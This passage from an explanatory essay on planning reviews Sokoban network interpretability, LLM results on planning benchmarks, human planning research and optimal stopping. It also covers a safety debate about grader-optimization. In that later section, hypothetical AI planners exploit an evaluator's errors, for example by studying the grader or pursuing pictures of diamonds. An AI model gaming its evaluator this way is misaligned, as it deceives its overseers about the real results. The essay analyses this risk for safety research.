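Networks that solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban provide a test of planning that doesn't rely on training with a search engine's output. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one by trial and error. Each level has four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 grid. The network receives no description of what its moves will do and has no built-in search, but it performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

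The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. These routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the predictions became more accurate during the extra 15 rounds of computation, so the network kept improving its plan while nothing on the board changed.

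To test whether the plan affected behaviour, researchers made levels with a short route, which the player normally took, and a long one. They then changed the network's internal values to represent "never" on squares along the short route and a step in the correct direction at the start of the long one. They used 200 levels for each type of route.

| What the researchers redirected | Solved by the long route | Solved by the long route with random changes |
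|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 90–99%, depending on the layer | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81%, depending on the layer | 4–32% |

Changing the plan therefore changed what the player did over many moves, often including how it solved the rest of the level.

It is less clear whether the network compares plans. In some examples it began with an appealing route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one, and in others it reassigned boxes to different targets. Bush and colleagues see this as evidence that the network evaluates plans, but they give only examples and do not measure how often it does so or what scores, if any, it assigns.

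*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a possible planning mechanism in the weights of a Sokoban network. Some of the network's internal values represent future moves, and its weights extend these forwards from boxes and backwards from goals. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can emerge. This form of backtracking tests unfinished routes and doesn't need a list of complete ones.

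A process like this could also explain why the player normally takes the shorter route. If two routes grow at the same speed from both ends, the shorter one connects first, so the network doesn't need to measure their lengths. The strength of each route's internal values could count as a score, in which case the network would be ranking partial plans, as A* does.

Most of the test levels were new instances. Bush and colleagues also show examples where the network made plans on levels with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appeared and disappeared. Those levels go beyond the ones used in training, but they are still Sokoban. The researchers say it is still an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

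### Language models on formal planning problems

Language models have seen many kinds of problem, and they can write out their reasoning before they answer. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested them on 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models had to write a complete, valid plan for each task without tools, and an exact checker marked it. The researchers also gave two planning programs 30 minutes per task. These were LAMA, an established program, and Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks. In a second test, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which does not affect the planning programs.

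| Planner | Tasks solved out of 360 | Tasks solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 solved one more task than LAMA overall, but their results differed by domain. In Spanner, a domain with a repetitive pattern of actions, GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. In Sokoban, GPT-5 solved 15 and LAMA solved 21. The language models also used far more computing power than the planning programs, which typically solved tasks within seconds on one processor core.

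#### What the reasoning text shows

Corrêa and colleagues had access to Gemini's reasoning text, which they describe as a mixture of domain-specific methods and general problem-solving. In the blocks world, the model often began by putting every block on the table, a simple method that doesn't involve comparing plans. The researchers give no example of the model writing several complete plans and choosing the best, but the test didn't require this because any valid plan counted.

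The text a model writes is an incomplete record of what it computes, so the model may still compare candidate plans internally. But the text shows that the model can use a general strategy where one exists. The results for different domains fit this, since the models did best where plans repeat a pattern and less well in Sokoban, where GenePlan also failed to find a general strategy.

The tasks were new instances, but most came from domains that a model may have met in training. Even with disguised names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output regularly identified four of the eight domains, including Sokoban and the blocks world, but never the other four. In those four, the model solved 134 tasks with disguised names and 141 with meaningful names. These tasks may have been closer to a new kind of problem for the model, though they were still less demanding than most new kinds of problem because the prompt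 stated every action's preconditions and effects.

#### What makes a problem hard for a language model

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separate the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty of reading its description. They first showed that an estimate based on relaxed problems predicted the length of the shortest plan well, with an average rank correlation of 0.931, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The estimate gave them a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on what the facts are called.

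They then gave a language model blocks-world problems and gradually replaced the names of the facts. The rules and the shortest plans stayed the same, so a planner would face exactly the same search, but the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no names replaced to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more and more of its plans contained badly written actions or actions that weren't possible at that point.

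Renaming doesn't change the number of candidate plans, so its effect on the model is hard to explain if that number determines how hard a problem is for the model. Much of the difficulty lay in applying the rules correctly. All the problems were new instances of the blocks world, though the model might not have recognized them as such with every name replaced.

#### What extra reasoning adds

GPT-5 solved 185 more tasks than GPT-4.1, and Corrêa and colleagues think this is probably because it was trained on problems that require reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were disguised, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments). But these comparisons don't show what the extra reasoning does.

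Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about parts of planning. The models answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or with files for organising a search. The files listed states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers.

A statistical analysis suggested that the questions tested two separate abilities. The first is following the rules, which means seeing which actions are possible, what state results from an action and whether a plan reaches its goal. The second is understanding the problem as a whole, such as knowing whether a fact can ever become true or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but improved the second very little. The search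 files gave no overall improvement over ordinary step-by-step reasoning in seven of the eight models that could use them properly.

Extra reasoning mostly helped these models step through actions correctly, and an explicit search procedure added little. But the models were much smaller than GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the questions covered parts of planning in existing domains rather than new kinds of problem. Huang and colleagues also found that the models' internal values held information that the models did not use in their answers. Probes of these values classified candidate answers as valid or invalid with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments.

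Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that solving each task separately wastes computation, because none of the work carries over to the next task. They would rather have language models write reusable planning programs, as in GenePlan. As with the chess networks, this moves work from run time to an earlier stage.

### How people look ahead

A person planning a trip often seems to imagine a few options and pick one, much as step 4 describes. Psychologists have found some support for this. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* and report that the main models treat planning as *tree search*, in which a person imagines possible actions, the situations they would lead to and the actions possible after that.

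The evidence is mostly indirect because nobody can watch a person form a plan. Researchers usually give people a task, write several models of how they might be choosing, and see which model best predicts their choices. The review's glossary defines planning as simulating possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Everyone who plans also ranks under that definition, so the experiments are better evidence than the definition is.

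Two experiments suggest that people compare partial plans. In the first, people moved through a network of choices where each step gained or lost points, and the best route included large losses that led to later gains. Their choices suggested that they considered several branches but dropped unpromising ones early. They also broke the task into smaller ones. In the second, people traced a path through discs scrolling down a touchscreen and earned more for larger discs. They seemed to plan several steps ahead, and they preferred looking less far ahead to judging the discs less precisely.

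The clearest case of people comparing whole plans comes from a task in which they chose a path through a small tree of items they had already ranked by preference. In the model that captured their choices, evidence builds up for each of the competing paths until one reaches a threshold. A person can consider every path in a tree that small, but this soon becomes impossible as trees get larger.

People also act without looking ahead. In the *two-step task*, a first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another, and choosing from that pair may earn money. Suppose someone wins after reaching the less likely pair. A person who relies on habit will tend to repeat the first choice because a reward followed it. Someone who plans ahead will tend to switch, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the winning pair. The original study found a mixture of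 the two. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that later researchers have questioned how well the task distinguishes habit from planning, since more sophisticated habits can look like planning, and people who plan with wrong assumptions can seem to be acting from habit.

The two methods can also work together. In one model, a person looks a few steps ahead and then judges the resulting situations by habit instead of imagining the rest. A chess program can similarly search a few moves ahead and use a network to score the resulting positions.

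Brain recordings provide some more direct evidence. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus, a region involved in navigation, represents places further along the possible paths. The sequence of places matches the route the rat then takes. In people, researchers have found a slower sequence that represents one imagined state about every 800 milliseconds. These recordings show that the brain simulates the future, but an animal could simulate several paths without scoring each one.

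Most of these experiments repeat one task many times, so they concern new instances of a familiar task, as does expert play. According to research cited in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), people look further ahead as they become more skilled at a game.

### Thinking about an unfamiliar game

People seem to look ahead much less in games they have never played. In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) described new board games in which players try to get a certain number of pieces in a row. People thought about each game for about a minute, without playing it, and then judged how fair and how fun it would be. A model that simulated parts of a few games, with almost no look-ahead, captured their judgments.

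The follow-up, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), also examined the moves people made and the moves they expected from others. Its model of a beginner, the "Intuitive Gamer", gives each possible move a rough score for how much it helps the player or blocks the opponent. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. The Intuitive Gamer matched people's moves and expectations better than an "Expert Gamer" model that looked further ahead.

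The model that best describes beginners ranks single moves, much as the program of Ruoss and colleagues does, rather than comparing complete strategies. It also samples its moves instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, which fits the way people often settle for a reasonable move.

A good fit can't prove that people use the same procedure, and judging whether a game is fair isn't the same as planning to win it. Still, of all these studies, the two on unfamiliar games come closest to testing people on a new kind of problem, because nobody had given the players a strategy. But anyone who has played noughts and crosses knows that it helps to extend a row and to block the opponent's, so the players started with a rough way to score moves.

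## From checking a plan to ranking plans

Step 5 goes from testing candidates to ranking them. But a generate-and-test planner keeps the first candidate that passes, which may not be the best.

### Keeping the first plan that passes

Suppose the dispatcher has a program that proposes orders of stops. Each proposal has a probability p of meeting every window, whatever happened to the ones before it, and she tests proposals until one passes. Let T be the average number of tests. She always makes one test, and with probability 1 − p it fails and she is back where she started, so

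T = 1 + (1 − p)T,

which gives T = 1/p. If one proposal in 100 works, she needs 100 tests on average. If the program improves until every second proposal works, she needs two. At p = 0.95 the first proposal nearly always passes, and at p = 1 she can do without the checker, as with the Logistics program that came with a proof.

She never compares two orders, however many she tests. Vendrov's definition of search in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* requires returning the best of several candidates, so she isn't searching by that definition.

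The formula applies to one problem at a time, and it assumes that a failed proposal doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. GPT-4 solved 40% of the blocks-world problems on its first try. If every problem had p = 0.4 and the attempts were independent, 15 tries with an exact checker would have solved 99.95% of them, because 0.6^15 is about 0.0005. It solved only 68%, so it must have had almost no chance on some of the problems or kept repeating its mistakes. In either case, more testing achieves little, and the planner needs a better proposer.

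A better proposer also helps if the checker makes mistakes, since fewer bad plans then reach it.

### When plans have to be compared

A pass-or-fail test is not enough when several plans pass and some cost more than others, or when no plan is certain to work. Suppose one round costs £200 and has a 90% chance of arriving on time, while another costs £260 and has a 97% chance. A checker that requires certainty rejects both, and one that accepts a 90% chance passes both, so the dispatcher has to score the rounds to choose between them. If a late round costs the firm £1,000 in refunds, the expected totals are £300 and £290, and she should take the more reliable round. If a late round costs £500, the totals are £250 and £275, and she should take the cheaper one.

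If she already has both plans in front of her, she will naturally rank them, but she may do better without ranking if she has to produce plans one at a time. In the earlier example with a perfect evaluator, scoring each plan took effort worth 0.1 standard deviations, and a planner that fixed the number of plans in advance did best with six. The best of six plans averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.67 after subtracting the effort of scoring all six.

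Suppose instead that the planner scores plans one by one and accepts the first that is at least 0.90 standard deviations above the mean. About 18% of plans are that good, so it scores 5.4 plans on average. The plan it accepts is on average 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.90 after subtracting the effort of scoring. Scoring plans requires an evaluator, but this planner compares each plan only with a fixed number. According to a standard result in optimal stopping theory, no other rule does better under these assumptions. The best threshold is the one at which the average gain from scoring another plan equals the effort of scoring it.

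To set the threshold, the planner has to know how good plans of this kind usually are. The dispatcher knows how long a normal round takes, but she doesn't know what to expect when evacuating a flooded district. She might have to draw up several evacuation plans to find out what a good one looks like, and then she may as well compare them. Ranking is therefore most useful for new kinds of problem. Even there she could compare parts of plans, much as the chess networks that score every move compare single moves.

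### Turner's critique of seeking high scores

In 2022 Turner published several essays criticizing a common design for AI systems, in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. An actor that works exactly as designed looks for plans with a high predicted diamond count. A plan that causes the grader to greatly overestimate the count would serve this purpose as well as one that really produces many diamonds.

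Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy cares only about how his mother would rate his plans. He uses a mental model of her to rate each plan, then picks the one with the highest rating. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans involving the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings than they should, and the boy starts to favor those plans. As he becomes more intelligent, he finds worse faults in the model. Scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head might produce a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

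In the other version, the boy cares about working hard. On his way into school he meets friends who are talking about a video game. He predicts that he will be distracted in maths, identifies the conversation as the cause, and walks away with an excuse about homework. He has removed a problem he foresaw without searching for the plan he would rate most highly.

Turner concludes that planning is not the same as seeking high evaluations, so he doesn't count picking the best of a few plans as grader-optimization. In December 2022 he clarified that he meant the term to cover only cases where the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimizes, not all optimization that includes a grader. His critique therefore targets systems that maximise a score over all plans, or try to. It doesn't rule out a planner that ranks a few plans, which he describes people doing.

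Turner also disputes step 1 for this design. He thinks judging a plan is no longer easier than making one if the proposer knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to get past it. The same problem had come up in the debate over the halting example.

#### Do people choose plans by an evaluator's output?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain might produce motivation, replied that human brains choose plans more or less by optimizing for the output of a grader. He didn't think it feasible to build a general AI that works any other way. In his view, Turner's real objection was to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of possible plans. A more complex grader, such as one that scores plans by their resemblance to a billion stored patterns, would work much the same if it lost a few of them.

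Byrnes later separated two claims. The first is that people do what they feel motivated to do, so some signal in the brain that a plan is a good idea determines which plan they follow. He considers this almost a tautology. The second is that people think about how to make that signal as strong as possible, which is true of a hedonist but not of people in general. Turner replied that he saw no disagreement between them, since he had never denied that a mind could contain such a signal.

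So both of them accept that human planning involves an evaluator, which supports part of step 5. But if "evaluator" means whatever causes one plan to be chosen, every planner has one by definition. Another participant pointed out that any function can be written as a search, in the same way that a bottle cap can be described as a perfect maximiser. Byrnes means something more specific, a signal in the brain that researchers could look for. Even if they found it, they would still have to show that it scores several complete plans before the person chooses.

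#### Turner's own planner

Turner wrote a few lines of code to sketch the kind of planner he prefers. It starts with a plan to do nothing. It generates five possible changes to the plan, predicts their consequences and adopts the first change that leads to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement.

This planner ranks plans, because it adopts a change only after scoring the plan with and without it and finding that the changed plan scores higher. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, said that the code surprised him because he would have expected Turner to call it a grader-optimizer, since it seemed to generate changes only to raise the evaluator's output.

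Turner answered that his planner uses the evaluator to accept or reject changes, whereas a grader-optimizer predicts the evaluator's output and plans around that prediction. To turn his planner into a grader-optimizer, he would replace "How many diamonds will there be?" with "What number will the diamond evaluator produce?" The part that suggests changes would also be different, because training would have rewarded it for raising that number. He said he was still somewhat confused about exactly where the line between the two lay, and none of the definitions he tried satisfied him.

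### Guided sampling

Charles Foster, who took part in the discussion as cfoster0, instead compared human planning to *classifier-guided diffusion*, a way of generating images. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until the result resembles the pictures it learned from. A classifier that recognises dogs, for example, can nudge each step towards a picture it would label as a dog. Foster thinks the brain similarly combines a model of plausible plans with nudges from a judgment about whether a plan would work.

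Without the model of plausible pictures, adjusting an image to maximise the classifier's score tends to produce meaningless patterns. Foster expects that someone who kept only the judgment of plans and maximised it would likewise get nonsense, or perhaps an endless chain of plans to make plans.

#### Sampling as maximisation with a penalty

Another commenter offered some algebra to show that guided sampling is still a form of maximisation. Let m(x) be the probability that the model of plausible plans produces plan x, and let u(x) be the plan's score. The planner doesn't choose a single plan. It chooses a set of probabilities q(x) and then draws a plan at random. It wants a high average score, but pays a penalty for departing from the model's probabilities. It therefore maximises

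Σ q(x) u(x) − Σ q(x) log(q(x) / m(x)).

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if q and m are identical and positive otherwise. Now define

q\*(x) = m(x) e^u(x) / Z,

where e^u(x) means e raised to the power of the score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to maximise becomes

log Z − Σ q(x) log(q(x) / q\*(x)).

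The planner can't change Z, and the remaining sum reaches its minimum of zero when q equals q\*. So the planner does best by multiplying the model's probability for each plan by e^u(x) and rescaling.

Suppose the dispatcher's model of plausible rounds contains three, and the last gets its high score from the typing error that lists a 40-minute trip as 4 minutes:

| Round | Probability in the model | Score | Probability with guidance | Probability if the scores count three times as much |
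|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual round | 90% | 0 | 51% | Under 0.1% |
| A sensible improvement | 9.9% | 2 | 41% | 1.2% |
| A round that relies on the typing error | 0.1% | 5 | 8% | 98.8% |

A planner that maximised the score would always choose the faulty round. The guided sampler chooses it 8% of the time, because such rounds are rare in the model. This protection disappears if the scores are weighted three times as heavily. The commenter who offered the algebra likewise said that the interesting cases have an extremely wide range of scores, and that the usual worries about maximisation may return there.

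Keeping the first plan that passes a test has a similar effect. It removes the plans that fail and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The commenter noted that the formula for q\* differs slightly, because it lowers the probability of a bad plan but never makes it zero.

#### The counterexample about essays

Another participant doubted that guided sampling and maximisation were equivalent and suggested a test. Suppose someone wants GPT-3 to write a 600-token essay praising a company. They could have it write five essays and keep the one that a program rates most positive. Or they could use the same program to score every possible 600-token text, with a penalty for improbable ones, and keep the highest scorer. He expected the first method to produce a reasonable essay and the second to produce something like "good" repeated 600 times.

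The penalty may not prevent this. Any particular sensible essay is extremely improbable, because there are so many possible ones. If each token has on average a one-in-eight chance of following the previous ones, the whole essay has a probability of about 1 in 2^1800. A model is very unlikely to start repeating itself, but after the first few repetitions each new one is almost certain. If the start has a probability of 1 in 2^100, the complete repetitive text might have a probability of about 1 in 2^109. Random sampling would almost never produce that text, even though it is far more probable than any particular sensible essay.

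The reply pointed out that the comparison fails because the penalty in the algebra applies to a whole set of probabilities and can't be split into a separate penalty for each text. Part of the penalty rewards spreading probability over many plans, and a rule that picks a single winner can't spread it. Foster accepted, at least roughly, that the right *probabilities* solve a maximisation problem. He denied that a plan drawn at random from them also solves one, and the algebra doesn't show that it does.

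A guided sampler can therefore contain an evaluator without ranking complete plans, because the nudges can shape a single candidate from start to finish. The person who picks the best of five essays does rank candidates, but there are only five and most of them are sensible.

### Where the few plans come from

Shah objected that considering only two or three plans is not in itself any safer, although it would seem to give people's evaluators few chances to go wrong. The plans are presumably not random, so we have to ask how the planner generated them.

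How often a planner picks a disastrous plan depends heavily on the proposer. Suppose each proposal is disastrous with probability ε, and the evaluator ranks disastrous plans above all others. The best-ranked of N plans is then disastrous with probability at most Nε. If one proposal in a million is disastrous, a planner that compares three plans picks a disaster at most three times in a million. If one proposal in three is disastrous, the same planner picks a disaster about 70% of the time.

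A planner that solves hard problems after considering only three plans must have a very good proposer, and some process must have made it good. If that process rewarded plans that a faulty evaluator scored highly, it could have built the evaluator's errors into the proposer. The trained planner might then exploit those errors even when it proposes a single plan and compares it with no others.

Shah made a similar argument against Turner's example of the hard-working boy. The mother might instead have produced a boy who values challenges that require hard work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Likewise, someone training an AI to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing *pictures* of diamonds. The AI would then value pictures and sincerely work towards them, with no grader to fool. Byrnes added that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of diamonds would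 think it had found an excellent way to make them, while its programmer would see an exploited loophole.

Turner replied that the two kinds of planner would propose different plans because their training had rewarded different things. A system that learned to make diamonds would tend to suggest better ways of making them, while one that learned to raise a grader's output might well suggest studying the grader. He also argued that a planner that can think about its own thinking would avoid fooling itself, because fooling itself would lead to fewer diamonds. Shah granted that training affects what a planner proposes, but thought a comparison of the two designs therefore had to include how each came about. Turner thought it much harder to get good results from a grader-optimizer, and Shah remained unsure which design was better.

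Both of them regard the proposer as part of the explanation, which matters for step 5. The number of plans a system compares is weak evidence of how strongly those plans have been selected.

### Choosing by a noisy score

Someone else in the discussion said that the more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also the more likely he is to hit on one that looks good and turns out very badly. How serious this risk is depends on the kind of errors the evaluator makes.

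Suppose each plan's true value is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator adds a random error drawn separately from an identical curve. The planner sees only the sum. Because values and errors vary equally, on average half of a high score comes from the plan's true value and half from error. The highest-scoring of ten plans has an average score of about 2.18 and an average true value of about 1.09. With 1,000 plans, these averages rise to about 4.58 and 2.29.

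The winner's true value is therefore lower than its score, and the gap grows with the number of plans. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. The planner still gains by comparing more plans, because the winner's true value more than doubles when the number of plans rises from ten to 1,000. A planner that knows the size of the errors can correct for this by halving every score, which makes its expectations accurate and leaves the ranking unchanged.

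Real evaluators can also have rare, large errors, like the wrong entry in the table of driving times. Suppose one plan in a million has a true value of −10 but a score of 20.

| Plans compared | Average score of the winner, ordinary errors only | Average true value of the winner, ordinary errors only | Average true value with the rare error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
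| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | −5.06 |

The rare error hardly affects a planner that compares 1,000 plans, because it encounters a faulty plan only once in 1,000 attempts. A planner that compares a million plans encounters at least one faulty plan 63% of the time, and then always chooses one. A planner that maximises over all plans is certain to choose a faulty one. With the rare error, a planner should eventually refuse to consider another plan, even for free. Turner mentions the common intuition that nobody should refuse, since they can ignore the extra plan if it's no better. That intuition is right on average when the error is ordinary random error.

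A planner that doesn't rank plans still has this problem if it sets a very high threshold. With ordinary errors, a planner that accepts the first plan scoring in the top 0.1% scores about 1,000 plans on average. The plan it accepts has an average score of 4.76 and an average true value of 2.38, both slightly higher than for the best-scoring of 1,000 plans. It will also accept the first faulty plan it meets, because faulty plans score 20, which is above any sensible threshold.

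All these figures assume that the planner comes across errors by chance. If it looks for them, the number of plans it considers no longer matters much. A program that scans the table for unusually short trips and builds rounds around them will find the 4-minute entry immediately, and the first round it proposes may depend on the mistake. The boy who studies his mother's ratings may also need only one plan.

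The boy who cares about working hard can still make a mistake. One participant imagined him reading popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distraction. Turner agreed that the boy might do something that foolish if he misjudged the risk. But the boy would have no reason to look for plans whose risks he was likely to misjudge, and he would drop the idea if he learned of the danger. The boy who wants only high ratings has no such reason to drop a plan when he discovers that its rating is wrong.
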